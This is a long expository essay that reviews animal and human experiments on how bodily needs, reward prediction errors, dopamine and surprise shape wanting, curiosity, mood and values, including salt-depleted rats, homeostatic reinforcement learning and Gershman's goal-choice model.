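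These responses resemble rules of thumb. Cool liquid in the mouth usually means that water will soon reach the blood, and a meal usually means that the body will soon need more water. The first rule briefly gives the wrong forecast with the metal. It does so with the salty water too, until a later signal, perhaps from the throat or stomach, corrects it. This correction doesn't change the body's need for water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes similar anticipation in the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

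Most of the recordings came from five mice, and the animals went without water for only one night. Their behaviour is consistent with both a controller with a built-in forecast and an active inference agent with a fixed preference for healthy blood. The experiments also do not show what would happen to the set point over a longer period. Testing whether it is a learned expectation would require keeping mice slightly dehydrated for weeks and checking whether the activity of their thirst neurons returned to its usual level.

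### Salt that no rat had wanted

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) studied rats that had never been short of salt. Occasionally, a metal lever came out of the cage wall as a sound played. Eight seconds later the lever withdrew, and a device sprayed water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to avoid the lever, and one kept to the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that induce a severe need for salt. When the lever next appeared, this time without the spray, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it.

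After the injection, the rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. A rat that had learned the lever's value by averaging past outcomes would not have done this. If each spray counted as −10, the lever would be worth −10 after training. The injection provides no new outcomes, so the value would stay at −10 and the rat would stay by the far wall until it had tasted salt in its new state.

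The rats predicted that salt would follow the lever both before and after the injection, but their response to the lever reversed. So what they predicted did not determine what they wanted, a result that the Humean account of belief and desire would lead us to expect. It also fits the repeated finding in earlier experiments that rats with a sudden need for salt return to places and cues associated with it, even ones that had meant little to them before.

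This result is hard to reconcile with one of Van de Cruys's definitions of reward. He writes that rewards are just expected or familiar sensory states, and that we can define a stimulus's reward value by how often an animal chooses it. The rats were very familiar with the salty spray but had never chosen it. If familiarity made it rewarding, they should have liked it during training, and if reward value depended on past choices, they should not have wanted it afterwards. Van de Cruys also allows for expected states that an animal inherits, which fit the result better.

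A supporter of active inference could say that the rat inherits a preference for a healthy level of sodium, and that it plans to approach the lever because of that preference and its forecast of salt. But the rat also needs to connect the taste of salt with the sodium in its body. It had never been short of sodium before, so it couldn't have learned this connection by finding that salt made it feel better, and at least part of the connection must be innate. Active inference can explain the experiment, but only by adding an inherited rule about what salt is worth in a given bodily state.

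*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule in an active inference model, although it simulates food, water and oxygen instead of salt. When the agent infers that it is thirsty, one version increases its preference for water, and another makes its body's thirst signal more reliable. Without either change, the agent survived for an average of 56 per cent of each episode. Changing the preferences alone raised this to 67 per cent, though that gain is uncertain because the number of layouts was small. Changing the reliability alone raised it to 83 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 94 per cent.

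In the first version, the agent wants water more when it is thirsty, without having learned that water is better then. This would be the natural way to model the salt-depleted rats. But the modellers wrote the rule that turns thirst into a stronger preference, and the agent did not derive it from the accuracy of its predictions. Grimbly and colleagues also warn that reproducing an animal's behaviour in a model doesn't show which mechanism the animal uses.

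### When rats have to learn what they need

Innate rules of this kind don't cover everything. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the salt result with an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and that pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty animal. Other rats, which had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty in a cage with neither lever nor chain, pressed the lever much more.

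Byrnes explains the difference by dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part consists of inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain rules such as "if I'm salt-deprived, then eating salt is good". The learning part contains the animal's model of the world, but it can pass only limited information to the steering part. This information consists of a general estimate of how well things are going, learned from past experience, and specific forecasts about the body, such as that salt is about to arrive in the mouth.

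In the salt experiment, the specific forecast is the same whether or not the rat is short of salt. The inherited circuit responds to that forecast with a good signal if the rat is short of salt and a bad signal if it isn't, so the rat's behaviour can change at once. The thirsty rats in the lever experiment had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. Byrnes suggests that the specific forecast fades over so many steps, leaving only the general estimate. These rats had learned that estimate while hungry, so it did not reflect their thirst.

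An accident in one of Balleine's early studies supports the idea that an action's distance from the reward matters. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when tested full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Rats that had learned while full pressed the lever slowly when tested hungry, but they opened the flap often. Opening the flap was the last step before the food, and it matched the rats' current need even though their lever pressing did not. The smell of food behind the flap could have caused this, but a more careful study in 1995 found the same pattern. Experience mattered a little for almost immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

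Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited in the evening. The next day he was thirsty and set out to buy another watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

Byrnes fitted his account to results he already knew, so they do not test it. But his account implies that the salt-depleted rats should be less eager if the experimenters put a delay or several more steps between the lever and the salt. That experiment would also show how far ahead an inherited rule can influence an animal's plans.

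If he is right, what an animal wants depends on a learned forecast, the state of its body, and an inherited rule that sets the value of the forecast outcome in that state. Only the forecast is strictly a prediction. Learning still shapes values on his account, because the general estimate comes from experience of signals that the steering circuits sent.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

A simple formula can connect bodily needs with learning from reward. The computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its set points, and reward as the fall in drive. With one need and squared distance, this gives

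drive = (set point − state)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's set point for energy is 100, its state is 80, and it eats a meal worth 15. Its drive falls from 20² to 5², so its reward is 400 − 25 = 375. If it eats the same meal when its state is already 100, its drive rises from 0 to 225, and the reward is −225.

| State before the meal | State after a meal of 15 | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
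|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 1600 | 625 | 975 |
| 80 | 95 | 400 | 25 | 375 |
| 95 | 110 | 25 | 100 | −75 |
| 100 | 115 | 0 | 225 | −225 |

Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal, and the same meal can change from a reward to a punishment. Researchers do not need to assign a separate reward to each food in each state, as they would in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the set point and the size of the meal determine all four rewards.

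An animal would lose reward overall by starving itself so that it would enjoy food more. If it let its state drop from 80 to 60 and then ate its way back to 80, it would lose 1200 in reward and then gain 1200, but the gain would count for less because it comes later. If a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, the total is −1200 + 0.9 × 1200 = −120, compared with 0 for staying at 80. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that an agent which maximises discounted reward of this kind also minimises its discounted deviation from its set points.

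In one earlier experiment used to test the model, rats received an injection of alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over several days the rats' temperature fell less because they had begun to produce heat in response to the cue. When the cue appeared without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, and after several such days the response weakened. The simulated animal showed the same pattern. It learned to act before its temperature fell because this kept its drive low, and its set point stayed fixed throughout.

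The model can also explain why animals often find food in the mouth more rewarding than the same nutrients delivered straight into a vein. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste and texture, because the real effect comes too late to guide learning. The later recordings from thirst neurons fit this suggestion well. But both comparisons use data that others had already collected, and the modellers could choose the exponent in the formula and the speed of learning to fit that data.

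The reward formula can explain the salt experiment only if the rat has some estimate of how salt affects its sodium level. The formula then makes salt rewarding when the rat is depleted. As with active inference, the estimate has to be partly innate for the rat to want the lever straight away.

Reward in this model depends on how much the error falls, much like valence in Van de Cruys's theory. But the error here is distance from a set point, which an accurate forecast does not reduce. If a mouse at 80 correctly predicts that it will starve, it has made no forecasting error, but its drive is still 400. As with other rewards, a supporter of active inference could convert this drive into a preference distribution, here a bell curve centred on 100.

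### Whether the body stores its targets

Some physiologists doubt that the body contains a target value like the number 100. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, trace one alternative to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who defined survival as keeping essential variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within bounds. This definition requires only a range, so nothing in the organism has to represent the middle of it.

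A steady temperature can also come from several mechanisms that have no common target. Suppose a body shivers below 36.5 degrees and sweats above 37.2. It will usually stay between these two temperatures without storing a set point, although an observer might infer one of about 36.9 from its readings. Some researchers on temperature regulation therefore prefer the term "balance point", meaning the temperature at which the effects of separate mechanisms offset each other.

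Body fat may be an even looser case. On the settling-point view, a heavier body uses more energy, so someone who starts eating more gains weight only until their energy use matches their intake. Their weight then levels off, even if no mechanism regulates it toward a particular value. Similarly, when rainfall increases, a lake whose outflow grows with depth rises only until outflow matches inflow again.

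A different doubt comes from the theory of allostasis, according to which the brain changes its targets to suit the demands it expects. The psychologists Douglas Ramsay and Stephen Woods gave rats nitrous oxide, which at first lowered their body temperature. After repeated doses, some rats became hotter than normal while still breathing the gas. A controller that only corrected deviations from a fixed set point would stop producing extra heat once the temperature was back to normal. The overshoot could mean that the target had moved, or that the rats had learned to produce heat in advance and produced too much. The second explanation would be consistent with a fixed target and a poor forecast.

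Fever is better evidence for a target that moves as a whole, because shivering, blood flow to the skin and the desire for a blanket all change together. The body may therefore have something close to a set point for some quantities and only a balance between mechanisms for others. If a quantity depends on a balance, the brain may not contain a target value that researchers could read directly. They would have to work out where the mechanisms balance, which could depend on the animal's food and climate.

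### Why animals seek positive errors

The meal's reward of 375 is different from the reward prediction error, which depends on what the mouse expected. If the mouse expected 375 and nothing else about its future has changed, the error is zero. If it expected only 300, the error is plus 75. In both cases, its distance from the set point has fallen from 20 to 5.

The macaque recordings showed that many dopamine neurons fire in the pattern of this signed error. *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg et al., 2013) tested whether the firing causes learning. The experimenters used rats that had already learned that a sound was followed by sugar, then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar. Normally a rat learns little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar. But when the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the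 sugar arrived, the rats later responded to the light as a sign of sugar. The stimulation had apparently acted as a positive error and caused them to learn. Rats will also press a lever repeatedly to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. If they treated the signal as an error to remove, they should avoid it.

Dopamine may do more than support learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and studied how much capacity for reward remained after dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine is responsible neither for pleasure nor for learning about reward. They argued that it gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, the pull that makes an animal want them. The later stimulation experiments strongly suggest that dopamine has some role in learning, but the salt experiment supports the idea that this pull can change without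 new learning. When the lever had become attractive, the salt-depleted rats had raised levels of a marker of recent activity in their dopamine system. This is a correlation, but it fits a system that combines a learned cue with the present state of the body.

Friston and Parr defend a rival account from active inference, in which dopamine reflects how confident the animal is in its plans. Under both accounts, an unexpected bell that announces juice produces a burst of dopamine, because the bell raises the reward the animal expects and also makes it clearer what to do. To distinguish the accounts, an experimenter has to change the expected reward without changing how clear it is what to do, or the reverse.

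In a 2009 study, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let monkeys choose between a target that led to a cue showing the size of their next drink and one that led to a meaningless cue. The monkeys preferred the informative cue, although their choice had no effect on the drink, and their dopamine neurons fired more when information was on offer. One might expect this if dopamine tracks a reduction in uncertainty. It also fits reward prediction error if monkeys find information rewarding. The result is evidence against the idea that monkeys value only drinks, but it doesn't show which account of dopamine is correct.

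### Looking for sensory errors in the cortex

If predictive processing is right, the cortex should also signal errors in its sensory predictions, whether or not they matter to the animal. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a 2012 experiment by the neuroscientist Georg Keller and colleagues, in which mice ran through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past at the speed of their running. When the walls suddenly stopped, some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly, as they would if they compared the movement the mouse expected with what it saw. However, later work suggested that some of these neurons may simply respond to the sight of a sudden stop, whatever the mouse expected.

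In *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues (2024) trained mice to run past a familiar sequence of striped patterns and occasionally replaced one of them. The visual cortex responded more strongly to the unexpected pattern, but mainly in neurons that already responded to that pattern. These neurons seemed to be amplifying the signal for the pattern shown, whereas an error signal in the strict sense would represent how that pattern differed from the expected one. If a mouse expected vertical stripes and saw horizontal ones, amplification would strengthen the response to horizontal stripes, while an error signal would also have to depend on the missing vertical stripes.

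Another difficulty is that neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus. A new sound after nine identical ones may cause a large response only because the neurons for the old sound have become less sensitive. An experiment can avoid this problem by making a change expected and a repetition unexpected. After many sequences of three identical patterns followed by a different one, the fourth pattern differs from the first three but is predictable. If the experimenter then shows four identical patterns, the last one is unexpected even though it repeats the one before it.

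Westerberg and colleagues used this method in a 2024 preprint, *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, with recordings from mice and monkeys. Early visual areas responded strongly to the change even when it was predictable, and hardly at all to the surprising repetition. Responses to the surprise appeared mainly in higher areas. These results count against the idea that every level of the cortex computes prediction errors in the same way. They are weaker evidence about what the cortex can do when a prediction is useful, because an animal that gains nothing from following the sequence may not predict it.

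A larger OpenScope project, which its organisers described in 2025, uses shared methods to compare several kinds of mismatch, including broken sequences and the sudden stops that Keller's mice encountered. A general error signal would be more plausible if the same cells responded to every kind, but if the cells differed, "prediction error" may be a common name for several mechanisms. Neither result would show whether a mismatch is pleasant or unpleasant for the mouse, because a neuron can respond to unexpected stripes without the mouse caring about them.

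## Human experiments on the predictable and the good

Unlike mice, people can say how they feel about a surprise. If low prediction error felt good and high error felt bad, people should be happiest with what they can foresee. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim by measuring how much people like things, how bored they get, which tasks they choose, how happy they feel from minute to minute, and what they approve of. These measures aren't interchangeable, since someone may choose a puzzle she doesn't enjoy, or enjoy a habit she disapproves of.

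### Familiar shapes and empty rooms

The mere exposure effect supports the claim most directly. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people liked nonsense words, invented characters and photographs of strangers more after seeing them repeatedly, even though nothing good had followed the exposures. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled 268 curves of liking against number of exposures, taken from 81 articles. On average, liking rose over the first exposures, levelled off and then fell.

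If predictable things feel good, we would expect the rise but not the fall, because a shape is even easier to predict on the fiftieth viewing than on the tenth. The rise could also occur because people relax about a new thing once they have met it several times without harm. These studies use things nobody had a reason to care about, so they can't show how much familiarity matters compared with other considerations.

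A study of boredom comes closer to Taylor's example of solitary confinement. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. About half rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of the scale. In one of the eleven studies, participants could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. They had felt the shock beforehand, and the analysis covers only those who had said they would pay to avoid it. In 15 minutes, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

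These people apparently found a very predictable room worse than a pain they already knew. But the room also lacked company, a phone and anything to do, so the experiment does not show that the lack of surprise specifically made them press the button. The sample was small, and about half of the people across the studies rated their time alone above the midpoint.

People choose to watch sport, and *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* found that greater surprise during a game was correlated with greater enjoyment of it. Close games produce suspense as well as surprise, so the correlation does not show that surprise caused the enjoyment. But if spectators disliked all prediction error, they would be better off watching matches whose scores they already knew.

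### Surprising chords

Researchers can measure surprise more exactly with music, because a computer model can learn which notes or chords usually follow which. The model can then calculate how uncertain a listener should be at each moment and how surprising the next note or chord is.

Suppose a pop song has repeated the same four chords so often that a listener gives the usual next chord a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05. Her uncertainty is low, at 0.20 nats. The usual chord would have a surprise of 0.05 nats and the alternative 3.00. In a less predictable passage, she thinks seven chords are possible, one with probability 0.4 and six with 0.1 each. Her uncertainty is then 1.75 nats, and the most likely chord would have a surprise of 0.92.

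Cheung and colleagues (2019) applied such a model to 80,000 chords from American hit songs and asked people to rate their pleasure as they listened to chord sequences from those songs. Listeners gave high ratings to surprising chords when they had felt sure what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had felt unsure. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, found the same pattern with melodies. They played 50 excerpts of about 30 seconds each, most of them unfamiliar, to 24 people in a brain scanner, who moved a joystick to show how much they liked the music.

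The usual chord in the repetitive song was not the favourite, although its uncertainty and surprise are both low. This counts against the idea that low error makes music pleasant. A simple taste for surprise doesn't explain the results either, because listeners also liked having an uncertain guess confirmed. Gold and colleagues suggest that people enjoy learning about musical structure. When a passage they thought they knew surprises them, they find out that there is more to learn, and when they hear an unsurprising note in an uncertain passage, they find out that their guess was right.

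That explanation is plausible, but neither study measured whether listeners learned anything. Both also used real music, in which composers had picked the surprises because they sounded good. Improbable notes played at random might not please listeners. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* reports that surprises in three pieces of music were associated with both increases and decreases in pleasantness, so the size of a surprise does not determine whether people enjoy it.

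### Choosing what to learn

Demski had suggested that curiosity follows the rate at which error changes. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea with 382 people in an online game. Players met four families of monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a flame, determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn.

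After 15 practice rounds with each family, everyone played 250 more rounds, choosing a family each time. The experimenters told one group to choose as they liked and the other to learn as much as possible for a test at the end.

| Monster family | Share of rounds, free choice | Share of rounds, preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature and a distraction | 21% | 19% |
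| Two features combined | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

On average, people with a free choice slightly favoured the easiest family, as someone who likes low error would. But 52 of these 186 people mastered all three learnable families without being asked, and they preferred the two hardest ones. People preparing for a test spent the most time on the random family, where their errors never fell.

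Ten and colleagues compared several models of these choices, and the best-fitting ones included learning progress, meaning the recent change in a player's share of correct guesses. If a player goes from 60 to 80 per cent correct on one family, her progress there is 20 points. It is zero on a family she has mastered, and close to zero on the random one, where she stays at about 50 per cent. Her current score also affected her choices. People tended to move away from tasks they found easy, while sensitivity to progress helped them avoid the task they could not learn. The popularity of the random family suggests that the first tendency can outweigh the second, perhaps because people take a low score as a reason to try harder.

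Other games have produced similar results. Poli, Meyer and colleagues' *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there, and that novelty also influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues' *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) found both influences in 102 Dutch four-year-olds who searched for hidden characters on a touchscreen.

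Researchers still disagree about exactly which quantity people follow. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue from results in machine learning that a learner should count both rises and falls in error, and call for experiments that can distinguish between the formulas. For example, if the monsters suddenly changed their tastes, a player's score would drop, which would be a good reason to stay and find out why. If the argument also holds for people, curiosity responds to rising error as well as falling error. But none of these games shows that progress feels good, because they recorded what people chose and not how much they enjoyed each round.

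### Happiness after wins and losses

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people each make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were. Participants began with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the start.

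A formula with three ingredients explained their ratings better than their total earnings did:

happiness = baseline + a × recent certain rewards + b × recent expected winnings + c × recent reward prediction errors

On average, an event's weight fell to 61 per cent of its previous value with each further trial, so a pound won five trials earlier had 8 per cent of the effect of a pound just won. The numbers a, b and c were all positive, and c was larger than b.

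Suppose that b is 4 points of happiness per pound and c is 6. A woman accepts a gamble with an even chance of £2. Her expected winnings are £1, which adds 4 points while she waits. If she wins, the reward prediction error is plus £1, which adds another 6 points, for a total of 10. If she loses, the total is −2. With a three-in-four chance of the same £2, she has 6 points while she waits, 9 if she wins and −3 if she loses. Better prospects therefore make the wait more pleasant but any given outcome less pleasant.

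In the first group, the formula explained about half of the variation in people's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the result in two further laboratory groups, including one in which participants could always see their earnings. They then put a shorter version into a phone app, where 18,420 people gave over 200,000 ratings and the same pattern appeared. A preregistered replication by an independent team, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the original results. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* mentions a later experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine levels amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

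These findings contradict the simple claim that error feels bad. Winning £1 more than expected and losing £1 more than expected are errors of the same size, but the win raises happiness and the loss lowers it. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* contrasts this with perceptual tasks, in which successful prediction does go with positive feelings. Someone can enjoy recognising a blurred picture and also enjoy a windfall she did not predict.

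Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked which prediction error happiness depends on when people have something to learn. Their 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. The prize for each car was shown on the screen and changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience how likely each car was to win. Their happiness followed the error about winning, not the error about money. If someone thought her car had a 30 per cent chance of winning and it won, the relevant error was 0.7 whether the prize was large or small.

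In this model, prediction errors can be positive or negative. If someone gives a car a 70 per cent chance of winning and it loses, the error is −0.7, and she learns as much from it as from an equally surprising win. Yet nearly all participants were happier after wins than after losses. So the experiment shows that people's moods track the information they need to learn from, but not that learning makes them happy regardless of what they learn, though the paper's title might suggest it.

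Researchers also disagree about whether feelings depend only on surprise. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) let people choose between two pictures and then showed them what each would have paid. This separates three possible causes of a good feeling: the money itself, the money compared with what the person expected (the prediction error), and the money compared with what the other picture would have paid. In the first study, 101 people rated their general mood. Prediction errors accounted for half of the measured effects, the comparison with the other picture for about a quarter, and the money itself for under a fifth. In the second study, 191 people rated how a particular choice or outcome made them feel, and the money itself accounted for 71 per cent of the measured effects and prediction errors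 for 4 per cent.

The second study also used a different payment scheme, but Parr and colleagues had expected the new question to draw attention to the money. If they were right, a researcher could find support for either theory by asking the question differently. The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports that only reward prediction errors mattered in its task, whereas Villano and Heller (2024) write in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* that computational work suggests that both surprises and outcomes matter.

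Feelings also affect what people do next. In a third study, with 421 participants, Parr and colleagues changed how people felt about a payment without changing its size, by showing them a second sum they might have received instead. People came to prefer pictures that had led to larger payments and, separately, pictures whose payments had felt better. This matters for a theory of values because a feeling can shape a preference even when the reward stays the same.

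Most of this evidence comes from experiments that involved small sums of money and lasted less than an hour. One exception is the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), which studied students waiting for real exam grades. It reports that the bad feelings after an unexpected grade lasted longer than the good ones. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* extends the idea to longer periods by treating mood as the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. Mood would then reflect whether things have been getting better or worse for a person, but not how good they are.

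### Pleasure as falling error

Some defenders of predictive processing think that they can explain boredom, curiosity and mood by the rate at which error falls. Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed the formal version in 2013, in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*:

valence = −(change in free energy ÷ time)

This has the same form as Van de Cruys's proposal, with free energy in place of prediction error. Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, tie valence to confidence instead. In their model, a simulated rat has positive valence when new evidence makes it more confident in its plans.

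Van de Cruys adds an idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier. People reduce errors all the time, for example when they walk down a street, and mostly feel nothing. He suggests that they learn to expect a certain rate of progress, and that emotion arises when the actual rate differs from it. Suppose a man learning Spanish takes a weekly test and expects to make four fewer mistakes each time. On this view, he would feel some emotion if he improved faster or slower than that.

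| Week | Mistakes | Fall since last week | Fall compared with the expected 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | −1 |

If pleasure depended on the level of error, he would be happiest in week 4. If it depended on how fast the error fell, he would enjoy every week, and week 2 the most. If it depends on how fast the error falls compared with what he expected, week 4 is a disappointment, even though his Spanish has never been better.

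This explains boredom well, because somebody who expects to make progress won't be content in a room with no error left to reduce. It also fits the learning games. Van de Cruys also cites an experiment on conflicting stimuli, such as the word "red" printed in blue. People found these unpleasant at first, but they felt better after solving one than after solving an easy one.

On the simplest version of Van de Cruys's theory, a robot that turned from a leaf blowing in the wind to a white wall should be delighted, because its prediction errors would fall sharply. To avoid this odd result, he holds that the brain compares errors only within one kind of activity. The restriction is reasonable, but it may exclude some real pleasures, such as coming home from a chaotic party to a quiet flat.

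The music results only partly fit the theory. In the wandering passage, the most likely chord produced less surprise than the listener should have expected (0.92 nats against 1.75), so the theory predicts that she would enjoy it. But the odd chord in the repetitive song produced 3.00 nats against an expected 0.20, and listeners liked such chords despite the sharp rise in error. A defender of the theory could say that the pleasure comes a moment later, when the listener works out how the chord fits. This would have to happen quickly, because Cheung and colleagues linked pleasure to single chords.

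Windfalls are harder for the theory to explain. Suppose a woman opens a letter and finds an unexpected refund of £50. Her prediction error rises, so the theory implies that she should feel bad. Van de Cruys replies that some evidence suggests people's first reaction to any surprise is negative, if only briefly, and that what follows matters more. But if the letter had contained an unexpected fine of £50, her error would have risen just as much, and she would have made sense of it just as fast. To explain why only the refund pleases her, the theory needs a set point for money, or for what money buys, so that the refund moves her towards it and the fine moves her away.

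In 2012 the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked a similar question about someone who has been poor all her life. If people want what they predict, she should turn down a winning lottery ticket. Van de Cruys answers that, at a higher level of the hierarchy, she still expects to be well fed and to provide for her family. Those expectations have persisted despite a lifetime of contrary evidence, so they are effectively set points.

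The theory therefore explains how feelings change over time much more convincingly than it explains what they are about. Testing it requires an independent measure of expected progress, just as testing Worley's account requires an independent measure of set points. A researcher could ask the man how many mistakes he expects to make next week, and then predict his mood from the difference between that number and the number he actually makes.

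### Choosing goals for the good news

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) later proposed that agents choose both their actions and their goals to maximise expected reward prediction error. Such agents seek good surprises, which makes them almost the opposite of Worley's controllers, which try to avoid surprise.

In his model, an agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 when it gets there. Before that, at each step, it has an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. The error at each step is the usual reward prediction error, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum:

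U = expected value of (error now + γ × next error + γ² × the one after, and so on)

Each error adds the discounted estimate for the next situation and subtracts the estimate for the present one. When we add up the whole sequence, the estimate for every later situation therefore appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

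U = true value of the starting situation − estimated value of the starting situation

Suppose a walker is two steps from a hilltop, where she will receive a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. She estimates the value of her current position at 0.5, the next at 0.7 and the top at 0.9. Her prediction errors are 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13, then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11, then 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 on arrival. Their discounted sum is 0.31. This equals the gap between the true value of her starting point, which is the reward discounted over two steps, or 0.81, and her estimate of 0.5.

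While her goal and her first estimate stay fixed, maximising U is the same as maximising value, so she will still take the shortest path. The two differ when she chooses her next goal. Once she has learned that the hill is worth 0.81 from where she stands, U is zero, and she has no reason to climb it again. An agent that maximised reward would climb the same hill forever. Goals she knows are impossible also score zero, so she ends up choosing things she can do better than she thinks.

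Gershman connects this with adaptation, the tendency to get used to good fortune. He cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier in general than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. Later evidence is less favourable to adaptation. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effect on happiness was significantly smaller. People's moods may adapt to wealth even though they still judge, reasonably, that they are better off.

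The model also has implications for when people want information. If a person's estimate is too high, the true value minus the estimate is negative, so she can expect bad news and has a motive to put it off. (Gershman's text calls the expected error positive in this case, but his formula and his argument about postponing bad news both require it to be negative.) People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. If the estimate is too low, the person should want to find out as soon as possible. Pigeons in a 1974 experiment preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, provided that a coloured light signalled early which result was coming.

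The Huntington's case supports the model better than the pigeon case does, because researchers measured people's optimism separately from their avoidance. Gershman has to suppose that the pigeons underestimated the food, since nobody measured their estimates separately from their choices. He argues that a long delay makes the estimate noisier and may lower it, and the birds' odd preference does occur mainly when the delay is long.

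It is also unclear how the agent could use the formula. To choose a goal by the gap between the goal's true value and the agent's estimate of it, the agent must have some idea of the true value, but if it had a better idea than its estimate, it should already have corrected the estimate. The agent could use past progress as a clue, as in the monster game. Gershman says that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm and that it remains an open question whether it is adequate as a theory of human goals.

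For human values, the larger difficulty is that people keep some goals even when pursuing them no longer brings surprises. A father still cares whether his daughter gets home safely after she has done so every evening for a year. Gershman allows for lasting goals with a mixed version of the model, in which the agent also gives some weight to value itself. But every goal in the basic model gives the same reward of 1, so a goal's value depends only on how likely the agent is to reach it and how soon. His examples include a man who visited 46,495 pubs to set a record. The model can explain why such a goal might hold someone's interest, but it has no term for whether the goal was worth having.

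Van de Cruys's and Gershman's theories are more similar than they sound. If "error" means distance from a set point, a fall in error is also a rise in value. The theories make different predictions when a person's forecast improves but their prospects get worse. For example, a man with strange symptoms may learn that he has a serious illness. His uncertainty falls, so a theory about errors in forecasts implies that he should feel better, whereas a theory about reward prediction error implies that he should feel worse. Few patients would call such a diagnosis good news, although some do report relief at finally having a name for what is wrong.

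### When common looks good

Social and moral values are a harder test, because people often approve of things that leave them worse off. Their moods also respond to more than their own winnings. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), unequal outcomes lowered people's average happiness even when the inequality was in their favour, and the strength of these reactions predicted how generously a person later shared money. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a partner's reward on the current trial accounted for 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in a participant's happiness, compared with 16 to 20 per cent for the participant's own reward. Reward prediction error can describe such reactions only after someone has specified that a partner's money, or an equal split,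 counts as a reward.

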